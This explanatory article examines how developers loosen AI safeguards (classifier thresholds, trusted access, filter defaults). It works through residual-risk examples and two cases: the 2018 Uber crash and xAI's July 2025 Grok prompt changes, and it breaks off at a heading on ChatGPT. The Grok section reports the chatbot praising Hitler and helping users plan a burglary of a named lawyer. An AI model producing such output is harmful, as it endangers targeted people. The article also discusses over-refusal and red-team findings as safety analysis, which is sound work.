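# Relaxing AI safety controls that prove too restrictive

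## What the controls are, how they err and what it means to relax one

AI safety controls, or safeguards, are limits that companies put on what their AI systems do and who can use them. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to make a nerve agent, and a coding assistant may ask before it deletes a file. Controls err by blocking harmless use or by letting harmful use through. Developers often find after launch that a control blocks far more than they would like. They may then relax it, meaning they deliberately loosen, replace or remove it. Some developers restore a control after relaxing it, or drop a planned relaxation before it takes effect, and both count as a reversal. Documented cases range from a self-driving test car in 2018 to filters and permission prompts in 2026.

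Developers mostly face pressure to relax controls, because a customer whose harmless request fails can complain the same day, while a harmful request that gets through may leave no trace that the developer sees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) identifies both the possible trade-off between stronger safeguards and a system's usefulness and the limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use as difficulties for policymakers. A developer deciding whether to relax a control therefore tends to have much better data on the annoyance it causes than on the harm it prevents.

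### The kinds of control

The control closest to the model is its training. Developers show a language model (the text-producing AI behind a chatbot) many examples of requests it should decline, and it learns to decline similar ones on its own. An example of such a trained refusal is a chatbot answering that it cannot assist when a user asks for help tracking an ex-partner's phone.

Developers also steer models with written instructions that precede every conversation and that users do not normally see. An online shop can instruct its assistant to discuss only orders and returns. Editing the instructions takes minutes and needs no retraining, so this is the quickest control to loosen. The process does not require anyone to test the new wording first.

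A safety classifier, commonly called a filter, is a separate AI system that checks requests, answers or actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. It is usually smaller than the model it protects. When a half-written answer disappears and a notice replaces it, a classifier has probably blocked it.

AI agents, which run programs, edit files and use websites on a person's behalf, need limits on what they do as well as what they say. A permission prompt asks the user to approve the agent's next step, such as deleting a folder. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. For example, it might let the agent edit one project folder but block internet access. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, people tend to trust automated systems more than they should, which makes their approvals less reliable, and a sandbox helps little when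 the agent's job requires it to act in the outside world.

Other controls work on the user rather than the request. In after-the-fact monitoring, the provider reviews logs for signs of misuse and may suspend an account. Microsoft does this on its Azure OpenAI service in addition to filtering content. Monitoring comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but it can prevent later ones and reveal patterns that no single request shows. Access limits restrict who can use a system or some of its features, for example by requiring an age check for adult content or an identity check for buyers of a powerful model.

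### False positives, misses and the threshold between them

A false positive is a harmless request or action that a control blocks. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful one that it lets through. Many false positives occur because a harmless request is worded like a harmful one. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts "How do I shoot someone?", which a model should refuse, with "Where can I shoot a good photo?", the sort of harmless question that models also refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a running program. The same paper describes the usual side effect of stricter training: a model that learns to reject more harmful prompts may also start rejecting more of these lookalikes.

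Classifiers make the trade-off easier to see, because most produce a score instead of a plain yes or no. The developer picks a threshold, and the classifier blocks whatever scores above it. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can ask nearly the same question, so the scores of harmless and harmful requests overlap, and no threshold separates them cleanly. Raising the threshold to block fewer harmless requests therefore also lets more harmful ones through.

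Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for programmers who build on its Gemini models, names the filter's settings. "Block most" stops content with a low, medium or high probability of being unsafe, "Block some" stops medium and high, "Block few" stops only high, and "Off" turns the filter off. The filter scores the probability that content is unsafe, regardless of severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader may find the slashing more severe. Such a filter can therefore block a trivial request and allow a serious one. Microsoft's filters, by contrast, use severity thresholds.

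Developers sometimes choose a threshold that they know will block harmless requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safety margin in Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for its model Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and accepted that users would find it frustrating.

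The margin also protects against people who try to trick the classifier. Many tricks unblock only one narrow kind of request, and with a wide margin that request is likely to be harmless. Narrowing the margin would remove some of this protection, but a test on ordinary harmful requests could still find the same miss rate as before.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models that anyone can download and found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it complies with harmful ones. A model that refuses a lot therefore isn't necessarily safe. On one set of test prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the harmless prompts but complied with 29.71% of the harmful ones. Airavata-7B did badly on both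 measures, at 40.70% and 11.70%. Other language models graded the answers, and the two graders differed substantially over what counted as harmful compliance, so the compliance figures are less certain than the refusal figures.

The study compares different models, and the trade-off remains within each one. But some models strike a much better balance than others, so a developer with a bad false-positive problem may have options besides loosening the threshold.

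### Seven ways to relax a control

**Moving the threshold** is the simplest way to relax a classifier. If nothing else about the classifier changes, loosening the threshold can reduce false positives and increase misses, but it can't increase false positives or reduce misses.

**Redrawing the definition of what is forbidden** changes the rule that the control enforces. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives from Anthropic's newest cybersecurity safeguards, partly because the model is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in software, though not to write code that exploits them. Under the new rule, giving an attacker a list of vulnerabilities no longer counts as a miss, whatever he does with it, so the measured miss rate can stay flat while harm increases. Alternatively, the newly allowed requests may never have been dangerous, in which case the change does no harm. Error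 rates alone are not enough to tell which has happened.

**Retraining or redesigning the control** can reduce both errors, because a better classifier separates the scores of harmless and harmful requests more clearly. Kim and Kim changed only the training examples, which typically pair a stock refusal ("I cannot help with that") with a reason. They found that training on the stock phrase makes a model react to surface cues. Models trained on the reasons alone refused fewer harmless questions and were comparably safe.

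*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger demonstration at Anthropic, which replaced a system that judged questions and answers separately with one that reads each answer together with its question. A first check that uses little compute covers all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier, so a false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Refusals on real traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, a comparison based on a great deal of traffic. Hired testers also looked for serious holes, defined as attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found 13 in about 695,000 attempts against the old system (0.0187 per thousand) and one in about 198,000 against the new (0.0051 per thousand). At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced only three or four, so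 the results suggest that the new system is more robust but leave the size of the gain uncertain.

In several comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues first set every classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Any difference in misses then came from the classifiers rather than their thresholds. Without a step like this, an outsider cannot tell a better classifier from one with a looser threshold.

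**Falling back to a weaker model** doesn't change the classifier's errors, but it makes each false positive less disruptive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that passes biology requests to Claude Opus 5, a capable model with less biological skill, when they trigger Fable 5's classifier.

A student with a homework question still gets an answer, though a less expert one. A harmful request that the classifier caught also gets an answer unless the weaker model declines it, so the safety of the arrangement depends on how little help the weaker model can give.

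**Giving vetted users looser limits**, or trusted access, eases the trade-off between blocking legitimate requests and allowing harmful ones but doesn't remove it, since few people who pass a check on identity and purpose intend harm. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gives approved security professionals fewer classifier refusals on its GPT-5.5 model but still restricts requests that could enable real-world harm. It has a similar programme for selected life-science institutions and acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Trusted access also adds a new risk, because anyone who steals an approved account or passes the check with a false identity gets the looser limits too.

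**Substituting another control** can lower both errors or raise both, depending on the substitute. In July 2024 Google set its adjustable Gemini filters to "Block some" by default. For Gemini 2.5 and later models the default is "Off", with the model's own behaviour replacing the filters. Google gives "the model's inherent safety" as the reason. Protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, stay on, and customers cannot adjust them. Google's guide gives no figures on how much harmful content the models stop without the filters, so a programmer who relies on the new default has to test that separately.

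**Removing the control** eliminates its false positives but lets through every harmful request it used to catch, unless something else stops it. Companies may restrict this step more tightly than a change of threshold. According to the early 2025 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, all customers could adjust the severity thresholds but needed approval to turn the filters partly or fully off.

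### Residual risk: an invented example

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines *residual risk* as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". For an AI system, this is the expected harm that remains under the current controls. In the simplest case, it is the number of misses multiplied by the average harm per miss.

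Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 10 are harmful. A strict filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average, it misses one harmful request every ten days and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones a day, or about a thousand for each harmful request it blocks.

The developer now loosens the filter and cuts false positives by 85%, to about 1,500 a day. The looser filter catches 95% of harmful requests and misses one every two days, five times as many as before. If the average miss does the same harm as before, residual risk has also risen fivefold. A retrained filter could cut false positives by the same 85% and catch 99.5% of harmful requests, which would halve the original risk.

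| | Strict filter | Looser filter | Retrained filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked per day | about 10,000 | about 1,500 | about 1,500 |
| Share of harmful requests caught | 99% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Harmful requests missed per day | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

A fall in false positives alone therefore doesn't show whether risk has changed. The 85% is close to a real figure, since Anthropic reported that its August 2026 update cut biology-related fallbacks by about that much. It said the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content, but gave no miss rate for either version.

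The looser filter may still be the right choice. Each day it lets through about 8,500 more harmless requests and misses 0.4 more harmful ones, or about 21,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That is clearly worthwhile if a miss means an offensive joke, but it may well not be if a miss could help someone make a weapon.

The developer would also struggle to detect the change in live traffic. Staff who read a thousand random requests a day would find one of the looser filter's misses about once every five and a half years. Developers therefore test filters on harmful requests that they write or collect, and more formal methods can turn the results into an estimate of risk.

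### Layers and independence

Few developers rely on one control. Bengio and colleagues describe defence in depth as layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others can still prevent the harm. They compare it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection. Defenders of a relaxation often argue that the loosened control was only one layer of several.

A monitor that misses 10% of harmful requests could be added behind the example's looser filter, which misses 5%. If the layers are independent, meaning that the monitor is no more likely to miss a request the filter has missed, together they miss 5% × 10% = 0.5% of harmful requests. At ten harmful requests a day, an average of 0.05 a day get past both layers, fewer than get past the strict filter alone.

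The comparison is fair only if the monitor is new. If it was already running behind the strict filter, the earlier joint miss rate was only 1% × 10% = 0.1%, and relaxing the filter still multiplied the misses by five.

Independence is also a strong assumption. Two layers trained on similar examples may miss the same disguised requests. In the worst case, the monitor misses everything the filter misses, and all 0.5 harmful requests a day get through. Researchers have measured how far real layers depart from independence, and multiplying their miss rates is safe only where such measurements support it.

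Any relaxation raises four questions. Did the developer relax a threshold, a rule, the classifier itself, or the limits for one group of users? What evidence did the developer have beforehand, and did it cover harmful requests that the control missed as well as complaints about harmless ones it stopped? Which other controls did the developer rely on instead, and had anyone tested them on the requests that the relaxed control used to stop? After the change, did the developer measure how much harm got through, or only how many harmless requests were no longer stopped?

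## Uber's self-driving test car, 2018: braking suppressed to avoid false alarms

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The case is useful because official investigators with access to the car's logs worked out how several safety controls interacted, which outsiders can rarely do for an AI company's safeguards. However, it is old by AI standards, and the car had little in common with a chatbot.

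The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes three controls that Uber had loosened or removed before the crash, each for a separate reason. In all three cases, the last safeguard left was the person in the driver's seat.

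### Three controls and the reasons for relaxing them

Uber had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. The system did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped in advance, while an employee, called the operator, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

Uber had built a delay into the system's emergency braking. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or if the braking would have to build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added the delay because it was concerned that the unfinished system might detect a hazard where none existed and make an extreme manoeuvre.

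This was a reasonable concern, since other drivers can run into a car that brakes hard for no reason. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents involving test cars in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of these.

If the danger remained after one second, the system braked up to its limit, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have softened the impact. Uber relied on the operator to handle these cases, but the system gave no alert when the one-second delay began. Streetsblog (2018) relayed a claim by two anonymous Uber sources that the company had also made the braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. The NTSB's final report does not include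 that claim.

Volvo had equipped the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to choose between two conflicting braking commands. The better-known explanation, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", appears in the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* and concerns Uber's own emergency braking, not Volvo's. With Volvo's system off, the car relied on Uber's, which was weaker in some respects. For example, Volvo's would brake to soften a collision that it could not prevent.

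Uber also used to put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat alongside and noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It told the NTSB that a new dashboard tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. An article republished by the AI Incident Database links the change to Uber's ambition to accumulate test miles. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators.

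The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists duties besides note-taking for the second operator, including identifying abnormal driving and calling out road signs. The NTSB considered the second operator a safety control who could spot hazards and whose presence reminded the driver to pay attention. After the change, the remaining operator had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

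Only the braking delay was a response to false positives. Uber switched off Volvo's system to resolve an engineering conflict and removed the second operator to expand testing.

### From detection to impact

The car was travelling at about 44 mph at night on a lit road with a 45 mph limit. The table combines the car's log with the NTSB's estimates of when the missing controls could have acted. Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light.

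| Seconds before impact | What Uber's system did | What a missing control could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; the system classified her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 4.2 | Lidar data changed the label to "other" (an unknown object), then back to vehicle; the system predicted that she would stay still | |
| 3.9 | It predicted that the "vehicle" would continue along the next lane | The car left a curve, and an attentive operator could now have seen her |
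| 3.8 to 2.7 | The label alternated between vehicle and "other" | |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | It classified her as a bicycle, first still, then moving along the next lane | Volvo's warning would have sounded at 2.5 seconds |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Volvo's brakes would have engaged at 1.4 seconds |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path; the one-second suppression began | Without suppression, hard braking could have begun |
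| 0.2 | Suppression ended; an alert sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel | |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph | |

The system detected Herzberg early but never recognised that she was crossing the road. Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded its record of where she had been. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

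The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

### How much difference each control could have made

Volvo simulated its own system in 20 versions of the crash, varying Herzberg's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. With automatic braking and no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the successful runs, the car did not need to stop completely because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

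These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. Volvo also had an interest in a good result. Its system's stated limit for pedestrians and cyclists was 43 mph, roughly the car's speed when the brakes would have engaged. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same car model and speed and a moving dummy with a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded only that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, which seems a fair reading.

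The NTSB did not estimate the effect of the one-second suppression on its own, but the logged speeds allow a rough calculation. Suppose Uber's system had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer prevent the collision. With the limit of 5 metres per second cubed on how quickly braking could increase, the car would not have reached full braking before it hit Herzberg, and would have hit her at about 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Under the limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s. The suppression therefore made the impact worse, but removing it alone would probably not have prevented the collision, because the system had recognised the danger too late.

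A second operator's effect is harder to judge, and nobody simulated it. That operator might have been looking at the laptop at the critical moment. But it seems more likely that a colleague in the next seat would have discouraged the driver from watching television, as she appears to have been doing.

### Risk assessment and supervision

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On the same stretch of road one lap earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails.

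Uber could have known that its human backup was unreliable. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phone use, of whom Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash before the night it happened.

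Uber also knew about jaywalking. Its training course included motorised pedestrian dummies, some set up to jaywalk, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on test drives. The operators' attention was even more important because Uber had prepared them for a hazard that its software made no allowance for.

The self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. Its head of operations handled safety as an extra duty and had no background in safety management. The NTSB noted that the division had a technical system-safety team, but concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's known limitations. It also concluded that switching off Volvo's system and removing the second operator had each taken away a layer of protection. The NTSB does not describe any assessment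 by Uber of the three changes together.

### What Uber restored

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. When it resumed on 20 December 2018, in Pittsburgh, it had reversed all three relaxations:

- It had phased out the one-second suppression, and the system now braked hard even if it could only soften an impact.
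- Volvo's warning and braking stayed on in automated mode. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority.
- Two people rode in every car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and reported it to a supervisor.

Within nine months, Uber and Volvo had solved the engineering conflict that had kept Volvo's automatic braking off. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for jaywalking pedestrians. Uber reported that in a simulation of the Tempe crash, the updated software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. That is encouraging, but the simulation tested many changes at once on the crash that had prompted most of them.

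Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed the suppression. But the new tests in Pittsburgh were also easier, with cars driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, whereas the Tempe cars had driven at up to 45 mph. The Pittsburgh results are therefore little evidence of how often the system would have braked needlessly in Tempe without the suppression.

### Where the NTSB placed responsibility

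The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

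The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company. CollisionWeek quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. A critic writing for Visual Expert objects that the NTSB's statement of cause leaves out the driving system, which failed to identify Herzberg and then, by design, waited another second before alerting the operator.

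The criticism is partly right, because the operator broke a clear rule and an attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash. But Uber had made her attention the only remaining protection, in a situation where the NTSB itself says people perform very poorly. The next operator would have been in the same position even if Uber had disciplined this one.

### How far the case carries over to software

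The clearest lesson, for chatbot filters as much as for brakes, is that developers who relax safety controls separately can underestimate the combined risk. Suppose a system has three independent safety layers, each of which misses 10% of hazards, so that together they miss 0.1%. One team removes a layer and expects the joint miss rate to rise to 1%, assuming that the other two layers remain. A second team removes another layer on the same assumption and also expects 1%. The actual rate is now 10%, because neither team accounted for the other's change.

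Uber replaced Volvo's braking with its own, which couldn't do everything Volvo's could. A model that takes over from a filter, as in Google's Gemini defaults, may likewise be unable to do everything the filter could.

A clean record was weak evidence of safety in Tempe and can be just as weak for software. Uber's fleet had driven the crash route about 50,000 times. Even if every lap had fairly tested the same system, 50,000 laps without a death would rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only a risk above about one death in 17,000 laps.

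The comparison is weaker for the human backup, because the car kept moving whether or not the operator responded, while a coding agent can wait for its user to answer a permission prompt. The user has time to read the prompt, but may still approve the action without reading it. Developers can also replay thousands of stored requests through a new filter before releasing it, which is much cheaper and safer than repeating a near-collision on a public road.

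In other ways software is harder to protect. Uber learned of its failure within minutes, whereas a chatbot's developer may never learn that an answer helped someone do harm. Chatbots also face deliberate attacks, which played no part in Herzberg's death. An attacker can try thousands of wordings until one gets past every layer of defence, and then share it with others.

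## Grok, July 2025: looser instructions withdrawn within days

In early July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, loosened the instructions for its chatbot Grok. Two days later, in public replies on Musk's social network X, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and explaining how to break into a named man's house. xAI switched off Grok's text replies and deleted one of the new instructions. It restored that instruction a week later, having by then blamed the episode on other instructions that it said a software update had added by accident.

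### Grok's system prompt

Uber had to change braking software and staffing to relax its controls, but xAI only had to edit Grok's system prompt, the written instructions that precede every conversation. Such an edit leaves the model unchanged, unlike rewriting the behaviour rules used in training, as OpenAI has done for ChatGPT's answers about suicide and self-harm. The developer can also undo the edit as quickly as it was made.

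xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after an earlier failure. As The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recounts, the company said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation on 14 May. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects, including a video of a cat drinking water. xAI responded by posting the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code that keeps a history of edits. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* named xAI and Anthropic as two of the few major AI companies to make theirs public. xAI also promised to review prompt changes and monitor Grok constantly, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*.

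### The complaints and the new lines

Musk complained mainly about Grok's politics, not about requests it refused. In June a user asked about political violence in the US, and Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and more deadly. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, Wall Street Journal, 2025) quotes Musk's response of 17 June that the answer was "objectively false" and that Grok was "parroting legacy media". The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that several studies support the claim that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier.

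On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". On Sunday 6 July, xAI added several lines to Grok's published prompt, as The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. They included instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to hold back "politically incorrect" claims if Grok had good evidence for them.

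In the same edit, xAI apparently also removed lines about being cautious with X posts and web search results. *No, Grok, No*, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Grok tester who noticed the deletion. It got less attention than the "politically incorrect" line, but it was arguably the clearer relaxation, because the deleted lines had limited what Grok would accept as evidence.

Users soon complained that Grok's answers leaned to the right. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that Grok had told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

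### From the update to the apology

xAI published its explanation on 12 July, and the website *Groks instructies* reproduces it in full. The table combines its times with those that Saeedy, The Verge and The Decoder reported, all converted to Pacific time.

| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | Grok repeats antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood |
| 6, 4:01 pm | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line and others to the published prompt |
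| 7, about 11 pm | A software update adds old instructions to the X bot's prompt |
| 8, morning | xAI notices "undesired responses" and starts to investigate |
| 8, about 3:13 pm | xAI disables the bot on X |
| 8, night | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line |
| 9 | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts"; xAI launches its next model, Grok 4 |
| 11 | xAI gives Grok new instructions |
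| 12 | xAI apologises and blames the update of 7 July |
| 15 | xAI restores permission for "politically incorrect" answers |

According to xAI, the faulty instructions were live for 16 hours. If "morning" meant Pacific time, at least three of those hours passed after staff had noticed the problem.

On 8 July Grok repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that it also named Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate". Users also used Grok to target Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer who often argues about politics on X. When one asked how to break into Stancil's house, Grok listed tools to bring and used his posting times to estimate when he would be asleep. Others got it to describe raping him. Stancil told Saeedy that there were "hundreds and hundreds" of such posts.

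The posts about Stancil show that the damage extended beyond the behavior xAI had meant to change. xAI had wanted Grok to defer less to the media and give unpopular opinions more readily, but it had not asked Grok to help with burglary, which developers normally train chatbots to refuse.

Burke (2025) reports in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* that the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, was among those who complained. Grok had also insulted politicians abroad. A Turkish court ordered it blocked, and Poland's digital affairs minister said he would ask the European Union to investigate. For a while after the shutdown, Grok could answer on X only with images.

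### How a few lines changed so much

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changed. It blamed three of Grok's instructions, all from the old set. One was to tell it like it is and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to understand a post's "tone, context and language" and reflect them in the answer. The last was to reply "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating what the post had already said.

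Each line looks fairly harmless alone. But matching the tone produces a cheerful comment in a thread about football and another antisemitic joke in a thread full of them, and the line about offending people removes a reason to hold back. Since the reply also has to be engaging and add something new, it is likely to be more extreme than the post it answers. xAI said that the lines made Grok "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" and reinforce hate speech already in the thread when it should have refused. The effect could also compound, because Grok's reply became part of the thread that its next reply had to match.

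The model's training also matters. Language models learn which kinds of sentence tend to occur together, and people who say online that they don't mind offending the politically correct often go on to write something worse. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that Grok's training data included X posts and that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

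This makes a prompt harder to adjust than a classifier's threshold, where the developer at least knows the direction of the effect in advance. An edited prompt can affect any answer in either direction.

The New York Times tested Grok's past published prompts through xAI's service for programmers, using 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July prompt, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right but, contrary to what Musk wanted, about a third to the left, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Times used survey questions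 rather than hostile threads, so its test doesn't show what caused the posts of 8 July.

### What xAI had tested, and what it promised

xAI said that it tests changes to Grok before releasing them on X. It first checks a new model's intelligence and "general hygiene", a term it did not define. Staff then connect the model to the X bot and test the whole system, including the system prompt, against the range of personas found on X. They also use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad answers.

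xAI's statement gives no results from these tests. It also leaves open whether the new lines of 6 July or the update of 7 July went through them. The update probably did not, at least in any useful form, since xAI says the old instructions got in unexpectedly. Trying the updated bot on a few hostile threads would probably have exposed the problem. xAI did much the same afterwards, when it simulated the threads that had set Grok off to confirm that its fix worked.

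Grok's posts also seem to have had little checking before they reached the public. In its first response, quoted by CBS News, xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". If an output filter was already running, it missed a great deal. That left Grok's trained refusals as the main safeguard, and the prompt could override them.

In its apology, xAI promised to publish the bot's new system prompt. It also said it had deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system and added monitoring tools and pre-release checks, but gave no details of either. It had made similar promises in May. Fortune (2025) pointed out the following week that xAI had launched Grok 4 without a safety report, which leading developers usually release alongside a major model. xAI said it had evaluated the model internally.

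### How well xAI's explanation holds up

According to xAI, it loosened the published prompt on purpose on 6 July, and the failure of 8 July came from a separate mistake, an update that added worse instructions. Some evidence supports this account. Mowshowitz noted that, by all reports at the time, people who used Grok privately did not get such answers, which points to a problem specific to the X bot. He also doubted that the "politically incorrect" line alone could have caused the posts, and was confident that it would not have done so in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He suspected additional training, but he was writing three days before xAI disclosed the other instructions, which could also explain the posts.

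The old instructions are hard to check. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the sentence about offending people appears nowhere in the history of Grok's published prompts, which xAI updates by hand. However, other old instructions, such as "You are extremely skeptical", match the prompt xAI published in May. xAI's claim that the text was old is therefore plausible, and the public record may have been incomplete.

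A bigger problem is that Grok's antisemitic replies about Hollywood came before the update, and even before xAI published the new lines. Its replies in May had also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. Either xAI had made other, unpublished changes, or the model was already prone to such answers and the July instructions made them much worse.

In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read says the prompt and new training data probably both played a part, and that Grok may have learned to imitate Musk. He also mentions a theory that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before its launch. The evidence is suggestive but thin. One reply about the financier Jeffrey Epstein was written as if Grok were Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to look up Musk's posts before answering some political questions. If the theory is right, the public and private versions may have been different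 models, and comparing them is weaker evidence of the prompt's effect. CBS News, however, attributed the posts to Grok 3.

xAI is probably right about the immediate trigger, since it could rerun the bot with and without each line and outsiders couldn't. But it did not say whether the old instructions would have done the same damage without the edit of 6 July. Both were in force on the night of 7 July. An instruction to match the tone of X posts seems more dangerous in a bot that has just lost its warning to be careful with them.

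### What xAI kept

xAI withdrew the permission to be politically incorrect only briefly. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that the revised prompt told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume bias both in the media and on X, so some caution about X posts had returned. On 15 July, xAI restored the permission in Grok 4's prompt, which allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported. This is consistent with xAI's diagnosis, which did not blame that line, but the company published no test of the restored wording.

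From December 2025, users got Grok to edit photos of women, and of some children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. X announced a block on such edits in January 2026, after lawmakers and regulators in several countries had objected. Unlike in July 2025, the company was adding limits to a feature it had launched with few effective ones, rather than restoring a control it had recently loosened.

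## ChatGPT's rules on suicide and self-harm, 2022 to 2026

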